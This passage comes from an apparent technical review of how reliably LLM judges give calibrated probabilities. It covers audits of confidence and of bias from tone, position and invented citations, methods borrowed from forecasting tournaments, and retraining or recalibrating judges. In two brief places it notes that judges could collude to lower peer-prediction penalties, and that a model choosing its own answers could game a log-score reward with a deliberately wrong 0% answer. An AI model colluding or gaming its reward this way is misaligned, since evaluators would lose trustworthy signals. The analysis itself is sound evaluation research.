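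Inflated confidence is therefore not inevitable. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7% of the questions. Always stating that figure would have given it a Brier score of 0.143, worse than its actual score, so its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. This may not hold when it judges, because a model's accuracy can differ between answering and judging. Tan and colleagues found that models judge the JudgeBench pairs about as accurately overall as they answer the underlying questions, but that the two accuracies differ within subjects. GPT-4o solved 73.8% of the programming problems but picked the right solution only 59.5% of the time. In mathematics, it solved 58.9% and picked the right solution 75.0% of the time.

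In their September 2026 audit, which tests judging directly, Li and colleagues asked each LLM judge for a verdict and a probability for every option, without an explanation. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were both right on 93.1% of the pairs, and the typed decision model Jev on 78.6%. Li and colleagues add up the squared errors for both options, which doubles the Brier score. Halved to match the scale that Tian and colleagues used, the scores are about 0.05 for GPT-6 Astra and about 0.15 for Jev. Each is better than the judge would have scored by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence. The chance that a right verdict carried higher confidence than a wrong one was 91% for GPT-6 Astra and 75% for Jev.

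Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 87.4% of the pairs, well above Jev, but it gave at least 90% confidence on 68% of its errors, compared with 25% for GPT-6 Astra and 12% for Jev. Reviewing only the verdicts with less than 90% confidence would therefore miss about two thirds of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors. But when Jev gave at least 90% confidence, it was wrong on 6.5% of verdicts (9 of 138), compared with 2.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

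Judges were again overconfident when they had nothing to check an answer against. Li and colleagues gave three judges 200 general answers that people had labelled for invented content, with no source document. GPT-5.4 agreed with 56.0% of the labels, GPT-4.1 mini with 54.0% and Jev with 53.5%, barely better than guessing. Their average confidence was 96%, 94% and 91%, respectively. Jev was no more confident in verdicts that matched the labels than in those that didn't. In a test with 400 summaries, where the judges could read the source document, all three agreed with 69% to 70% of the labels. The two sets also differ in other ways. Many everyday uses of a judge are more like the first set than like JudgeBench. Neither test included GPT-6 Astra.

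### When an irrelevant change overturns a confident verdict

An audit of this kind shows how often confident verdicts are right, but not whether a change that should not matter could overturn them. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tests the eight typed decision models on both questions and seven LLM judges on the second. The LLM judges are two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and five from 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B). The tests come mostly from CALM, an earlier collection of bias tests for LLM judges. Each judge compares two answers, then compares them again after one change, such as an invented citation or a note that most people prefer the worse answer.

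To allow for chance reversals, the researchers also sent every original prompt twice. They measure bias by the excess:

$$E=\text{share reversed after the change}-\text{share reversed on repetition}.$$

This underestimates the effect of the change. If chance reverses 10 verdicts in 100 and the change independently reverses 20, some verdicts are reversed twice and return to the original, so the excess is 16, not 20. The paper calls a judge biased on a test only if the 95% confidence interval for the excess is entirely above 5 in 100.

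The table gives the excess per 100 verdicts for five of the twelve tests, with the range across judges for each group.

| Change | Typed decision models (8) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | LLM judges of 2026 (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swap places | 8–24 | 37 | 21 | 1–6 |
| Emotional tone | 24–39 | 17 | 30 | 29–38 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 8–38 | 7 | 14 | 26–35 |
| Padding on the better answer | 2–14 | 7 | 4 | 10–19 |
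| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 3–27 | 15 | 3 | 1–6 |

Position bias, the best-known fault of LLM judges, had nearly disappeared from the 2026 LLM judges, but all eight typed decision models still had it, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore the order. Some of these models are fine-tuned versions of ordinary language models, and the conversion can apparently add a bias. A claimed majority had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B (6) but a strong effect on two typed decision models built on it, Perplexity Decider and Clef (26 and 27). The experiment can't show whether the extra training, the form of the request or the missing explanation caused the difference.

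The judges' sensitivity to emotional tone had not weakened. GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten one answer in each pair to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. Rewriting the worse answer had almost no effect, because the judges already preferred the other one. Rewriting the better answer lowered the median typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42% and the median 2026 LLM judge's from 97% to 30%. Sad, angry and fearful rewrites reversed far more verdicts than cheerful ones.

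Both answers in these pairs were correct, so the results don't show that judges accepted false answers. In one pair, both give the price of a pen as one dollar, but the better answer explains the calculation clearly and the worse one rambles through it in slang. A judge that switches to the slang answer when the clear one is rewritten to sound fearful has changed its assessment of the presentation. The rewrite may also have made the better answer less clear, in which case part of the change was justified. The paper acknowledges that only rewrites with equal clarity could isolate the effect of tone. The result resembles that of Datta and Baitalik's experiment, in which tone decided most comparisons between two correct answers.

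Irrelevant changes were usually less likely to reverse a verdict when the typed decision model had given it a higher probability. In most tests, the changes reversed 30% of the verdicts given with less than 60% confidence and 3% of those given with more than 90%. Each additional ten points of confidence roughly halved the odds of a reversal. In the two exceptions, an emotional tone on the better answer reversed about half of the verdicts given with more than 90% confidence, and an invented citation on the better answer reversed 14%.

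With a citation on the worse answer, a swap, a claimed majority or an emotional tone, the median typed decision model kept its verdict but shifted its probability by more than ten points on 19% to 24% of the prompts. These shifts don't affect a leaderboard that counts wins, but they change the reward when a developer trains a model on the probabilities.

The audit tested four emotional tones but no assertive wording. Judges marked the emotional tones down, whereas earlier experiments found that judges sometimes reward an assertive answer and sometimes penalise it. The results therefore don't show whether "undoubtedly" would overturn a 2026 judge's confident verdict. Li and colleagues ran a slightly closer test using pairs from RM-Bench, which presents the same right and wrong answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. Among the verdicts Jev gave with at least 90% confidence, 1.5% were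 wrong when the right answer was the more elaborate one, and 7.9% were wrong when the wrong answer was. Elaborate writing misled GPT-6 Astra much less. Its accuracy fell from 91.8% when the styles matched to 90.1% when the wrong answer was more elaborate, while Jev's fell from 85.4% to 76.6%.

Better-calibrated models were not less biased. On the 439 debatable pairs, Solar Decide had the worst ECE (0.25), with 90% average confidence and 67% accuracy, but it showed bias on only three tests, fewer than any other typed decision model. Perplexity Decider had an ECE of only 0.07 but was among the models most easily swayed by a claimed majority. Across the eight models, the rank correlations of ECE and the Brier score with average bias ranged from −0.36 to 0.40, depending on the measure and the set of pairs. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relation in either direction. Solar's low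 count is also partly due to noise, because it reversed about one verdict in ten when it saw the same debatable pair again, which made any additional reversals caused by bias hard to measure. The LLM judges returned no probabilities in this experiment, so their calibration could not be compared with their bias.

### Contested labels and public questions

An audit treats its labels as correct, which is safer for arithmetic problems than for matters of taste. The labels for the 439 debatable pairs come from datasets made to train models, and some of the rejected answers may be as good as the preferred ones. One task is to translate a Turkish sentence that begins "Buradaki amacım", which means "my purpose here". The preferred answer has "the purpose here" and adds a detailed justification, while the rejected answer has "my purpose here" and a shorter justification. A judge could reasonably choose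 either, but if it chooses the rejected translation with 80% confidence, the audit counts that as a confident error.

The size of a gap gives some idea of whether bad labels could explain it. If a judge is truly right with probability $a$ and a share $e$ of the labels is wrong at random, it will appear to be right with probability

$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e.$$

On these pairs, Jev had an average confidence of 83% and an accuracy of 78%. If about 8% of the labels were wrong, a judge that was right 83% of the time would still score about 78%, so the audit can't establish that Jev was overconfident. Label errors could fully explain Solar's gap of 23 points only if about 29% of the labels were wrong. However, label errors may not be random, and if several judges share the annotators' preferences, the labels can also make those judges look better calibrated than they are.

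Li and colleagues show that correcting labels can change which judge looks better. HaluEval, one of their test sets, has labels for whether a source text supports an answer. With the original labels, Jev had a slightly better Brier score than GPT-6 Astra across 3,000 answers. A reviewer who could not see the labels or the judges' outputs then took a sample of 240 answers and checked those that at least one judge had supposedly got wrong, plus a few controls. Of the 26 answers that both judges had supposedly got wrong, 24 had labels that the source text did not support. After the corrections, GPT-6 Astra's Brier score on the sample was about half of Jev's. The review missed most wrong labels that both judges agreed with, so the corrected scores probably overstate both judges' performance. The JudgeBench labels proved much more reliable. Of 69 pairs on which the two judges disagreed, the reviewer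 sided with GPT-6 Astra on 57 and with Jev on one, and could not decide on the other 11.

Labels don't affect the bias tests in the same way, because these tests compare two verdicts from the same judge. A judge that changes its verdict when the answers swap places has responded to something irrelevant, even if the label for the Turkish translation is wrong.

JudgeBench has been public since October 2024, and its questions come from older public collections, so newer models may have seen some of them in training. A judge that remembers an answer will be right and confident, which improves its accuracy, ECE and Brier score without making it more reliable on new questions. None of these audits measures how much of the improvement since 2024 comes from memory. Private questions like those of ffrench-Constant and colleagues avoid this problem, but outsiders can't check whether the answers are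 right. Anyone can repeat JudgeBench's procedure with questions published after a model's training ended, but the new pairs would help only until later models trained on them.

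## Methods from forecasting tournaments and how they carry over to judging

A model may do well on a public benchmark because the answers were in its training data. Forecasters have no such advantage because they state their probabilities before anyone knows the outcome. *Forecasting Tournaments* describes contests that compare people, teams and algorithms on equal terms to find which give the most accurate probabilities. An LLM judge that returns a probability has much the same task as a forecaster, so its evaluators can use many of the same methods.

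### How a tournament works

In a forecasting tournament, an organiser writes a question about a future event, with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. One question from 2011 was whether Silvio Berlusconi would resign, lose a vote or otherwise leave office before 1 January 2012. Each forecaster enters a probability and may revise it until the question closes. The organiser then scores the recorded probabilities with a proper scoring rule, usually the Brier score.

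Scores are comparable only on the same questions, so leaderboards on the public site GJ Open rank people by how much more accurate they were than the crowd, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. By this measure, a forecaster who had a Brier score of 0.20 on questions where the crowd scored 0.25 did better than one who had 0.10 where the crowd scored 0.05.

### What the Good Judgment Project found

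IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015 in which five university teams competed. The Good Judgment Project won every year. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments from the first two years, which covered 199 questions.

In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to groups that differed in training and in contact with other forecasters. The more effective of two training modules took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events happen, average several estimates and beware of overconfidence. Teams of up to 25 people shared articles and criticised each other's reasoning on a website. For the second year, the researchers put 60 of the best performers, about the top 2%, in five teams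 of twelve. They called these people superforecasters.

The table shows average Brier scores from the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts. This version of the score adds the squared errors for both outcomes, so a 50% forecast on a yes-no question scores 0.50.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
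| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training had a modest but lasting effect. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of it improved forecasts by 6% to 11% in each of four years. Working in a team helped more. Training and teamwork both improved calibration and discrimination, but even trained forecasters remained somewhat overconfident. When forecasters said 100% soon after a question opened, they were right only about 70% of the time.

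The superforecasters' lead is harder to interpret because the researchers selected them instead of assigning them at random. They had talent and able team-mates, and they also worked harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Luck explains little of their lead, because people who had merely been lucky would have fallen back towards the average on new questions. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters did not fall back, two years in a row.

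Luck matters a great deal on a single question. One question asked about lethal clashes at sea, and most forecasters thought one unlikely. In December 2011, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coastguard officer, which settled the question. Trained teams scored 1.44 on it, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

The project also had to combine thousands of forecasts into one. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes the rule that worked best, which gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with a record of accuracy or effort, averaged the forecasts on the log-odds scale, and then usually moved the result further from 50%. The combined forecasts beat the simple average of a control group by up to 60%, though this may reflect better forecasters as well as a better formula.

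### Extremising an average forecast

Moving an average away from 50% is called extremising. If $p$ is the average probability and $a$ is an exponent fitted to past questions, the adjusted forecast is

$$t(p)=\frac{p^a}{p^a+(1-p)^a}.$$

Extremizing multiplies the log-odds of a probability $p$, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by $a$. Suppose three judges each give answer A a 70% chance of being right. The odds are 7 to 3, or 2.33 to 1. Doubling the log-odds ($a = 2$) squares the odds to 5.44 to 1, or about 84%, which is higher than any of the judges' estimates.

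*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why moving an averaged forecast away from 50% can make it more accurate. First, someone who should say 99% can overshoot by only one point but undershoot by many, so errors near the ends of the scale mostly pull the mean towards 50%. Second, forecasters hold back because they know they lack information. If each of them says 60% for a different reason, anyone who knew all the reasons could be more confident than 60%.

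Extremising therefore assumes that the judges hold at least partly separate information. If their evidence were fully independent and they had started from even odds, the exponent should be 3, and the three judges at 70% would justify an answer of 93%. If they all relied on the same evidence, the exponent should be 1, and the answer would stay at 70%. LLM judges read the same text, and many learned from similar data or from each other's output, so three of them may be closer to one judge asked three times than to three independent judges.

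Baron and colleagues tested the adjustment on 80 questions from the tournament's first year. For people who rated themselves less expert, the best exponent for the mean forecast was 3.08, and it improved the Brier score from 0.196 to 0.139. For self-rated experts, the best exponent was 2.43, and it improved the score from 0.187 to 0.148. Experts presumably had more of the available information and so gave less cautious forecasts. The researchers fitted the exponents to the same questions they used to measure the gain, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new questions.

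They also mention data in which the best exponent was below 1, presumably because the original judgments were too extreme. The same could easily be true of overconfident LLM judges. If three similar judges all report 90% and are right in 75% of such cases, the correct exponent is 0.5, and doubling the log-odds would raise their 90% to nearly 99%.

*Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* recommends moving the average away from the base rate rather than from 50%. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, and three judges give one of them 70%. Since 70% is below the base rate, each judge has seen some reason to doubt the answer. Doubling the distance from the base rate on the log-odds scale gives 58%, whereas the usual formula, which doubles the distance from 50%, gives 84%. On several public datasets, the paper's method made the average less extreme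 in 18% to 73% of cases.

### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) asked in *Bias, Information, Noise* why training, teams and talent selection improved forecasts. Their model has three components, which they illustrate with a forecaster who has to give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. The correct answer is 25%.

Suppose forecasters estimate the chance that a fair coin lands heads on both of two tosses. Someone who sees the first toss says 0% after tails and 50% after heads, so these forecasts vary because the forecaster has information. Someone who sees the first toss but believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 0% or 60%. These forecasts are too high on average, which is bias. Someone who mistakes an unrelated coin for the first toss also says 0% or 50%, but this variation is noise because it is unrelated to the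 outcome.

A forecaster who always says 25%, the base rate, has an expected Brier score of 0.188. The informed forecaster scores 0.125, the informed but biased one 0.130, and the noisy one 0.250. In this example, a modest bias does little harm, but noise makes the forecaster worse than one who knows only the base rate.

Real forecasts mix the three components, so the model estimates them from many forecasts on many questions. The model assumes that forecasters respond to normally distributed signals and don't know about their own bias or noise. Because the effect of changing one component depends on the other two, the method averages each component's effect over all six orders in which the three could change. By this analysis, all three methods improved tournament forecasts made 30 days before the outcome mainly by reducing noise, even the training designed to reduce bias. In a companion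 paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää and colleagues found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise.

For a judge, bias would mean passing too many answers or too few. Information would come from noticing real errors, and noise would include verdicts that change when the judge sees the same answer again. A wording bias is harder to classify. If a judge adds ten points to assertive answers and takes ten from hedged ones, its average may be correct, and if tone is unrelated to correctness, these shifts will count as noise in the model. Averaging removes noise only when it differs between judges. If every judge adds ten points to assertive answers, the panel's average for those answers will also be ten points too high.

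### Training forecasters on different scoring rules

Every strictly proper scoring rule gives its best expected score to an honest probability. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether these rules also work equally well as training rewards. They trained five versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-no questions about news events, changing only the reward. For each question, the model read summaries of articles published before a cutoff date and gave a probability. The researchers then tested each version on 965 other questions.

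Besides the log and Brier scores, they used the spherical score and two rules from the beta family. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by $\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on errors near 50%. The last three columns show how much each component is estimated to have contributed to the improvement, as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score.

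| Training reward | Brier score | ECE | AUC | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | – | – | – |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

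The log and Brier versions had nearly the same Brier score. The log version was better calibrated and less noisy, but the Brier version used more information about the outcome.

Scoring rules with the same optimum can still train a model differently because training compares several sampled forecasts on the same question. If the event happens, a forecast of 10% beats one of 1% by 2.30 under the log score, about ten times the margin by which 50% beats 40%. Under the Brier score, the same two margins are 0.17 and 0.11. Training on the log score therefore penalizes confident errors much more heavily than training on the Brier score. Turtel and colleagues reduced this effect somewhat by treating all forecasts below 0.1% as 0.1%.

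Random variation in training could have produced some of the differences, so the researchers trained the log and Brier versions three times each. On average, the log version now had a slightly better Brier score (0.165 against 0.166), and AUC was identical. The log version was still better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.043 against 0.066. The Brier version again had more information, while the log version had less bias and noise. The other three rules had only one run each. The versions also wrote reasoning of very different lengths, from about 360 to 2,700 tokens, so they differed in more than the reward.

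Turtel and colleagues suggest choosing a reward by how people will use the forecasts. Low noise is valuable when someone acts on a single forecast. A noisier forecaster with little bias may be a good choice when several forecasts are averaged, and more information is especially useful for ranking cases or setting priorities. The same reasoning could apply to judges, although the experiment trained none. The log score is also safer here than it was for models that choose their own answers. Those models could score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which a forecaster or judge can't do when it must give a probability for a fixed statement.

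### How AI forecasters are scored, and how good they are

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a continuing test of AI forecasters on questions from the prediction market Kalshi. A contract on such a market pays one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 80 cents implies a probability of about 80%. Every model receives the same news and the current market price before giving its own probability, which separates the models' judgment from their skill at searching.

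Prophet Arena reports the Brier score, ECE and the return from betting one dollar on each question where the model disagrees with the market price. It also scores the market as a forecaster. A Brier score would be hard to interpret without this baseline, because the same event can be very uncertain a week ahead and nearly settled an hour before the end.

On 1,367 events up to October 2025, about three quarters of them about sport, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187, each with a margin of error of 0.006. GPT-5 could see the market price, which makes the near-tie less impressive. Its ECE was lower than the market's, 0.042 against 0.069, but betting on its forecasts returned only 94 cents per dollar.

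Those models are now a year out of date. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov quote older benchmark scores of 0.096 for superforecasters, 0.121 for the general public and 0.122 to 0.136 for the leading models of the time. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, July 2026) cites research in which models trained by reinforcement learning rival or surpass human forecasters on prediction markets and open-ended questions. Its own experiments show that stated probabilities can still be poorly calibrated. Small classifiers that used a model's internal activity to predict whether its forecast was right had a much lower ECE than the model's stated confidence.

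### A tournament for judges

Suppose an organiser wants to know which of two judges gives better probabilities when grading single answers, and whether tone affects either of them. The organiser writes several hundred new questions with checkable answers and collects one answer to each, of which 60% are right. They then write a plain, an assertive and a hedged version of every answer, making sure the hedges don't withdraw the answer. They keep the labels hidden until both judges have finished. Sending questions to a commercial model reveals them to its developer, so the next round will need new ones.

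Both judges receive the same instructions and material, and for each version they return a single probability that the answer is right. They may reason first, but the organiser ignores the written reasoning because a fluent explanation could sway a reader and might not describe what produced the number. Sarfati and colleagues removed influential evidence from a forecaster's material, and in 23% of the cases with a large effect, the forecast changed without a matching change in the written reasoning. The organiser should also accept probabilities finer than multiples of 10%, because rounding superforecasters' predictions to the nearest 10% made them significantly less accurate.

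The baseline is a dummy judge that always states the base rate. If earlier practice items suggest 60%, its Brier score will be 0.24. A skill score expresses how far a judge improves on that:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{B_{\text{judge}}}{B_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

A judge with a Brier score of 0.168 has a skill of 30%, and one with 0.198 has 17.5%. A judge that does worse than the dummy has negative skill, even if its verdicts sound accurate. Events happened in 28.5% of the test questions used by Turtel and colleagues, so by the same calculation gpt-oss-120b had a skill of about 9% before training and 19% after training on the Brier score.

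To compare the two judges, the organiser subtracts their squared errors on each answer and averages the differences. Hard answers raise both errors, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. The number of answers needed depends on the smallest gap worth detecting, $\Delta$, and on the standard deviation of the per-answer differences, $s$. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap at the usual 5% significance level,

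$$n=\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,s}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

Reliably detecting a gap of 0.03 with a spread of 0.25 takes about 545 answers. Halving the gap quadruples the number to about 2,180. At the same spread, JudgeBench's 350 pairs are enough to reliably detect gaps of about 0.037 or larger, while 100 items are enough only for gaps of 0.07 or larger. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov faced this limit when they compared five ways of coordinating copies of one model on the same 100 prediction markets. No pairwise difference remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

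The spread of the score differences between two judges should come from a pilot. If the judges make similar mistakes, those differences vary less and the comparison needs fewer items. Turtel and colleagues report a confidence interval for the gap between their Brier version and the untrained model that implies a spread of roughly 0.16. With that spread, about 220 questions would be enough to detect a gap of 0.03.

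A judge that misunderstands a question will probably get all three versions of an answer wrong, so the organiser averages the judge's three errors and counts them as one item. Turtel and colleagues took a similar precaution by keeping all five forecasts on a question together when they estimated their margins of error. The organiser measures the effect of tone by comparing a judge's probabilities for the plain and assertive versions, which requires no labels.

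If the organiser enters twenty judges instead of two, the winner will probably have won partly because of luck. A second round on new items shows how much luck mattered, as a second year did for the superforecasters.

### When no outcome ever arrives

Forecasting tournaments use questions that later events settle, such as whether Berlusconi would leave office by a given date. No later event will show which of two condolence letters is better written. A judge that does well on factual questions may still be unreliable on letters, where it has to weigh tone, tact and taste. Organisers can make the question resolvable by asking which letter a group of people will prefer, but then the judge is forecasting the group's opinion.

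Under the Brier score, the judge then does best by reporting the share of annotators who would prefer a given letter. A single vote is a very noisy label for that share. A judge that correctly says 70% has an expected squared error of 0.21 against one annotator's vote, but only 0.021 against the share among ten annotators.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, shows how this noise can affect training. Levy took school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75, treated each answer as a percentage chance, and replaced it with 100 with that probability and 0 otherwise. One run on these labels did nearly as well as training on the true answers, but another, with different random draws, did little better than training that rewarded only the correct format. For the forecasting experiments, Levy used market prices as targets instead of outcomes. The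 share of annotators who prefer an answer plays a similar role for judges, and in both cases the model learns to match the consensus whether or not it is right. If 70% of annotators prefer a letter only because it sounds more assured, the judge that reports 70% gets the best score.

In reciprocal scoring, each forecaster predicts what other capable forecasters will say, and the organiser scores the prediction against their actual answers, so no separate group of annotators is needed. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with questions that did resolve. It found that forecasters working under this rule were as accurate as those working under an ordinary proper scoring rule, and that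 both groups beat a control group. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) recommends such measures for matters that are hard to score objectively, including how insightful an explanation is, which is close to what many LLM judges assess.

The method depends on the other judges having no shared bias. Suppose an answer deserves 40%, but its assertive tone leads every other judge to say 55%. A judge that correctly reports 40% receives a penalty of 0.0225, while one that reports 55% receives none. Even a judge that can correct for the tone therefore scores best by reporting the 55% it expects from the others.

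In peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, a judge gives an ordinary verdict and the organiser works out what it implies about another judge's verdict. Suppose 60% of letters are good and each judge recognises a letter's quality 80% of the time, independently of the others. If one judge finds a letter good, the chance that another will agree is 71%. If the first judge finds it bad, the chance that another will call it good is 36%. The organiser takes the percentage that corresponds to the judge's reported verdict, treats it as a forecast of the other verdict, and gives it a Brier score. As long as the other judge is honest, a judge that finds a letter good expects a penalty of 0.204 for saying so and 0.327 for saying the opposite, so it does better by being honest.

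Judges can also lower their penalties by colluding. If they all call every letter good, each has a penalty of only 0.082. Later versions of the method prevent this by subtracting the agreement expected between verdicts on unrelated letters, so judges who always give the same verdict get no credit.

That correction doesn't remove a shared response to tone, because tone differs from letter to letter just as quality does. In the example, honest judges of quality agree on 68% of letters, about 17 points more often than their verdicts on unrelated letters would match. Tone is easier to recognise. If half the letters sound assured, and judges who look only for that assured tone agree 95% of the time, their agreement is 45 points above chance. The scheme would give them a much larger reward than judges who assess quality.

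None of these scores can detect an error that every judge and annotator makes, because the consensus contains it too. The organiser needs evidence from outside the consensus, such as how the judges respond to reworded versions of the same letter. If every judge raises its probability when a letter becomes more assertive and nothing else changes, the organiser can see the shared response without a label. To decide how much of that response is an error, the organiser still needs a view on how assured a condolence letter should sound.

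## Trials of retrained, recalibrated and combined judges

Tournament scoring can show that a judge's probabilities are poor but can't improve them. Developers have tried retraining judges, adjusting their probabilities afterwards, combining several judges, and passing doubtful verdicts to a stronger one. These trials mostly measured accuracy, calibration and cost, so their effects on wording bias have to be inferred from how each method works.

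### Training a judge to predict votes

Developers usually train a judge on the majority's choice, which treats a six-to-four split like a unanimous vote. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) instead trained judges to predict how the votes split. They trained two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to read a request with two answers and write the probability that answer B was better.

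The researchers compared two kinds of training with the same budget of 50,000 votes. For supervised fine-tuning, they used 5,000 pairs with ten votes each and trained the model to imitate text that gave the share of votes for B, such as 0.7 for seven votes. For reinforcement learning, they used 50,000 pairs with one vote each. The judge wrote a probability $p$ and received a reward of $1-(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the vote went to B and 0 otherwise. Replies without a readable probability received zero. This reward is based on the Brier score, which is proper, so reporting the true share gives the highest average reward even though the judge is trained on only one vote per pair. Another version used the log score instead, with probabilities limited to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

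The table gives Gemma's results on 1,000 other pairs with ten votes each. Temperature scaling adjusts the untrained model's probabilities and changes nothing else.

| Method | Agreement with majority | Squared error against vote share | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written confidence, no training | 77.7% | 0.126 | 0.162 | 0.118 |
| Temperature scaling | 80.7% | 0.084 | 0.122 | 0.083 |
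| Fine-tuning on vote shares | 83.1% | 0.097 | 0.126 | 0.097 |
| Log reward | 85.5% | 0.093 | 0.117 | 0.114 |
| Brier reward | 87.1% | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.088 |

The Brier reward did best on every metric except ECE, where temperature scaling did slightly better without any retraining. For Qwen, though, the Brier reward also had the lowest ECE (0.102, against 0.153 for temperature scaling). Part of the improvement in Brier score comes from better verdicts, since the trained judges predicted the majority more often.

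*Judging with Confidence* concludes that a budget is better spent on many pairs with one vote each than on fewer pairs with ten. That may be right, but the two groups also differed in training method, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more pairs from the benefit of the reward. Training with the Brier reward also reduced position bias. Qwen's written probabilities favoured the same answer in both orders for 49.6% of pairs before training and 90.1% after. The training data contained each pair in both orders, which probably explains some of that gain.

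All these votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which took on a random persona for each vote. If Gemini favours assertive answers, a judge gets a higher reward by predicting that preference. The researchers also tested the judges on PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 comparisons, each labelled by three human annotators. The Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward agreed with the human majority on 73.2% of them, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. This test measured only the judges' verdicts, so the evidence that their probabilities improved still comes from Gemini's votes.

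### Reading confidence from internal states

*Calibrating LLM Judges* adds a linear probe to an unchanged judge. At every token, a language model computes a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each of the last token's activations by a learned weight and sums the results to estimate the probability that the verdict is right. Training chooses the weights that give the lowest Brier score on verdicts with known labels. The trained probe needs only one verdict from the judge, so it takes about a tenth of the computation of counting ten verdicts.

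The researchers trained their probes on PPE, which has about 10,200 pairs with human preferences and 12,700 with a checkable right answer. They tested the probes on held-out PPE pairs and on two other benchmarks, JudgeBench and the generally easier RewardBench. The table shows ECE for one judge, Qwen 32B.

| Test | Written confidence | Share of ten verdicts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, checkable answers | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
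| PPE, human preferences | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

For all eight judges, the probe had a lower ECE than written confidence on JudgeBench and a higher one on RewardBench. Judges get most RewardBench pairs right, so their usual high confidence roughly matches their accuracy there, while the probe's confidence estimates are too low.

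According to the paper, caution is an advantage in medicine or law, where a confident error can do serious harm. The probes' most confident verdicts were right more often, but there were fewer of them. A cautious probe therefore also sends human reviewers more verdicts that were already correct and didn't need checking.

The judges also had to express their uncertainty in words before each verdict, so the probes could use the judges' own hedges. In principle, a probe could learn that a judge errs more often when the answer it is grading contains a hedge, if the training examples showed this pattern, but the paper does not test this. Probes also need access to a model's activations, which companies that sell a model as an online service generally don't provide.

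### Adjusting the numbers afterwards

The cheapest repair is a one-dimensional map, a rule that takes a judge's stated probability and returns a different one, using no other information. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant $T$:

$$\log\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)}=\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

A stated 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which $T=2$ reduces to 3 to 1, or 75%. A $T$ above 1 moves probabilities towards 50%, and a $T$ below 1 moves them away from it, as extremising does. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another, so it can also shift every probability up or down. For both methods, an evaluator chooses the constants that give the lowest log loss on a set of labelled verdicts.

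These maps normally keep verdicts in the same order of confidence, so they can't improve discrimination. They also can't correct a wording bias, because if the judge gives an assertive answer and a hedged one the same probability, the map adjusts both to the same value.

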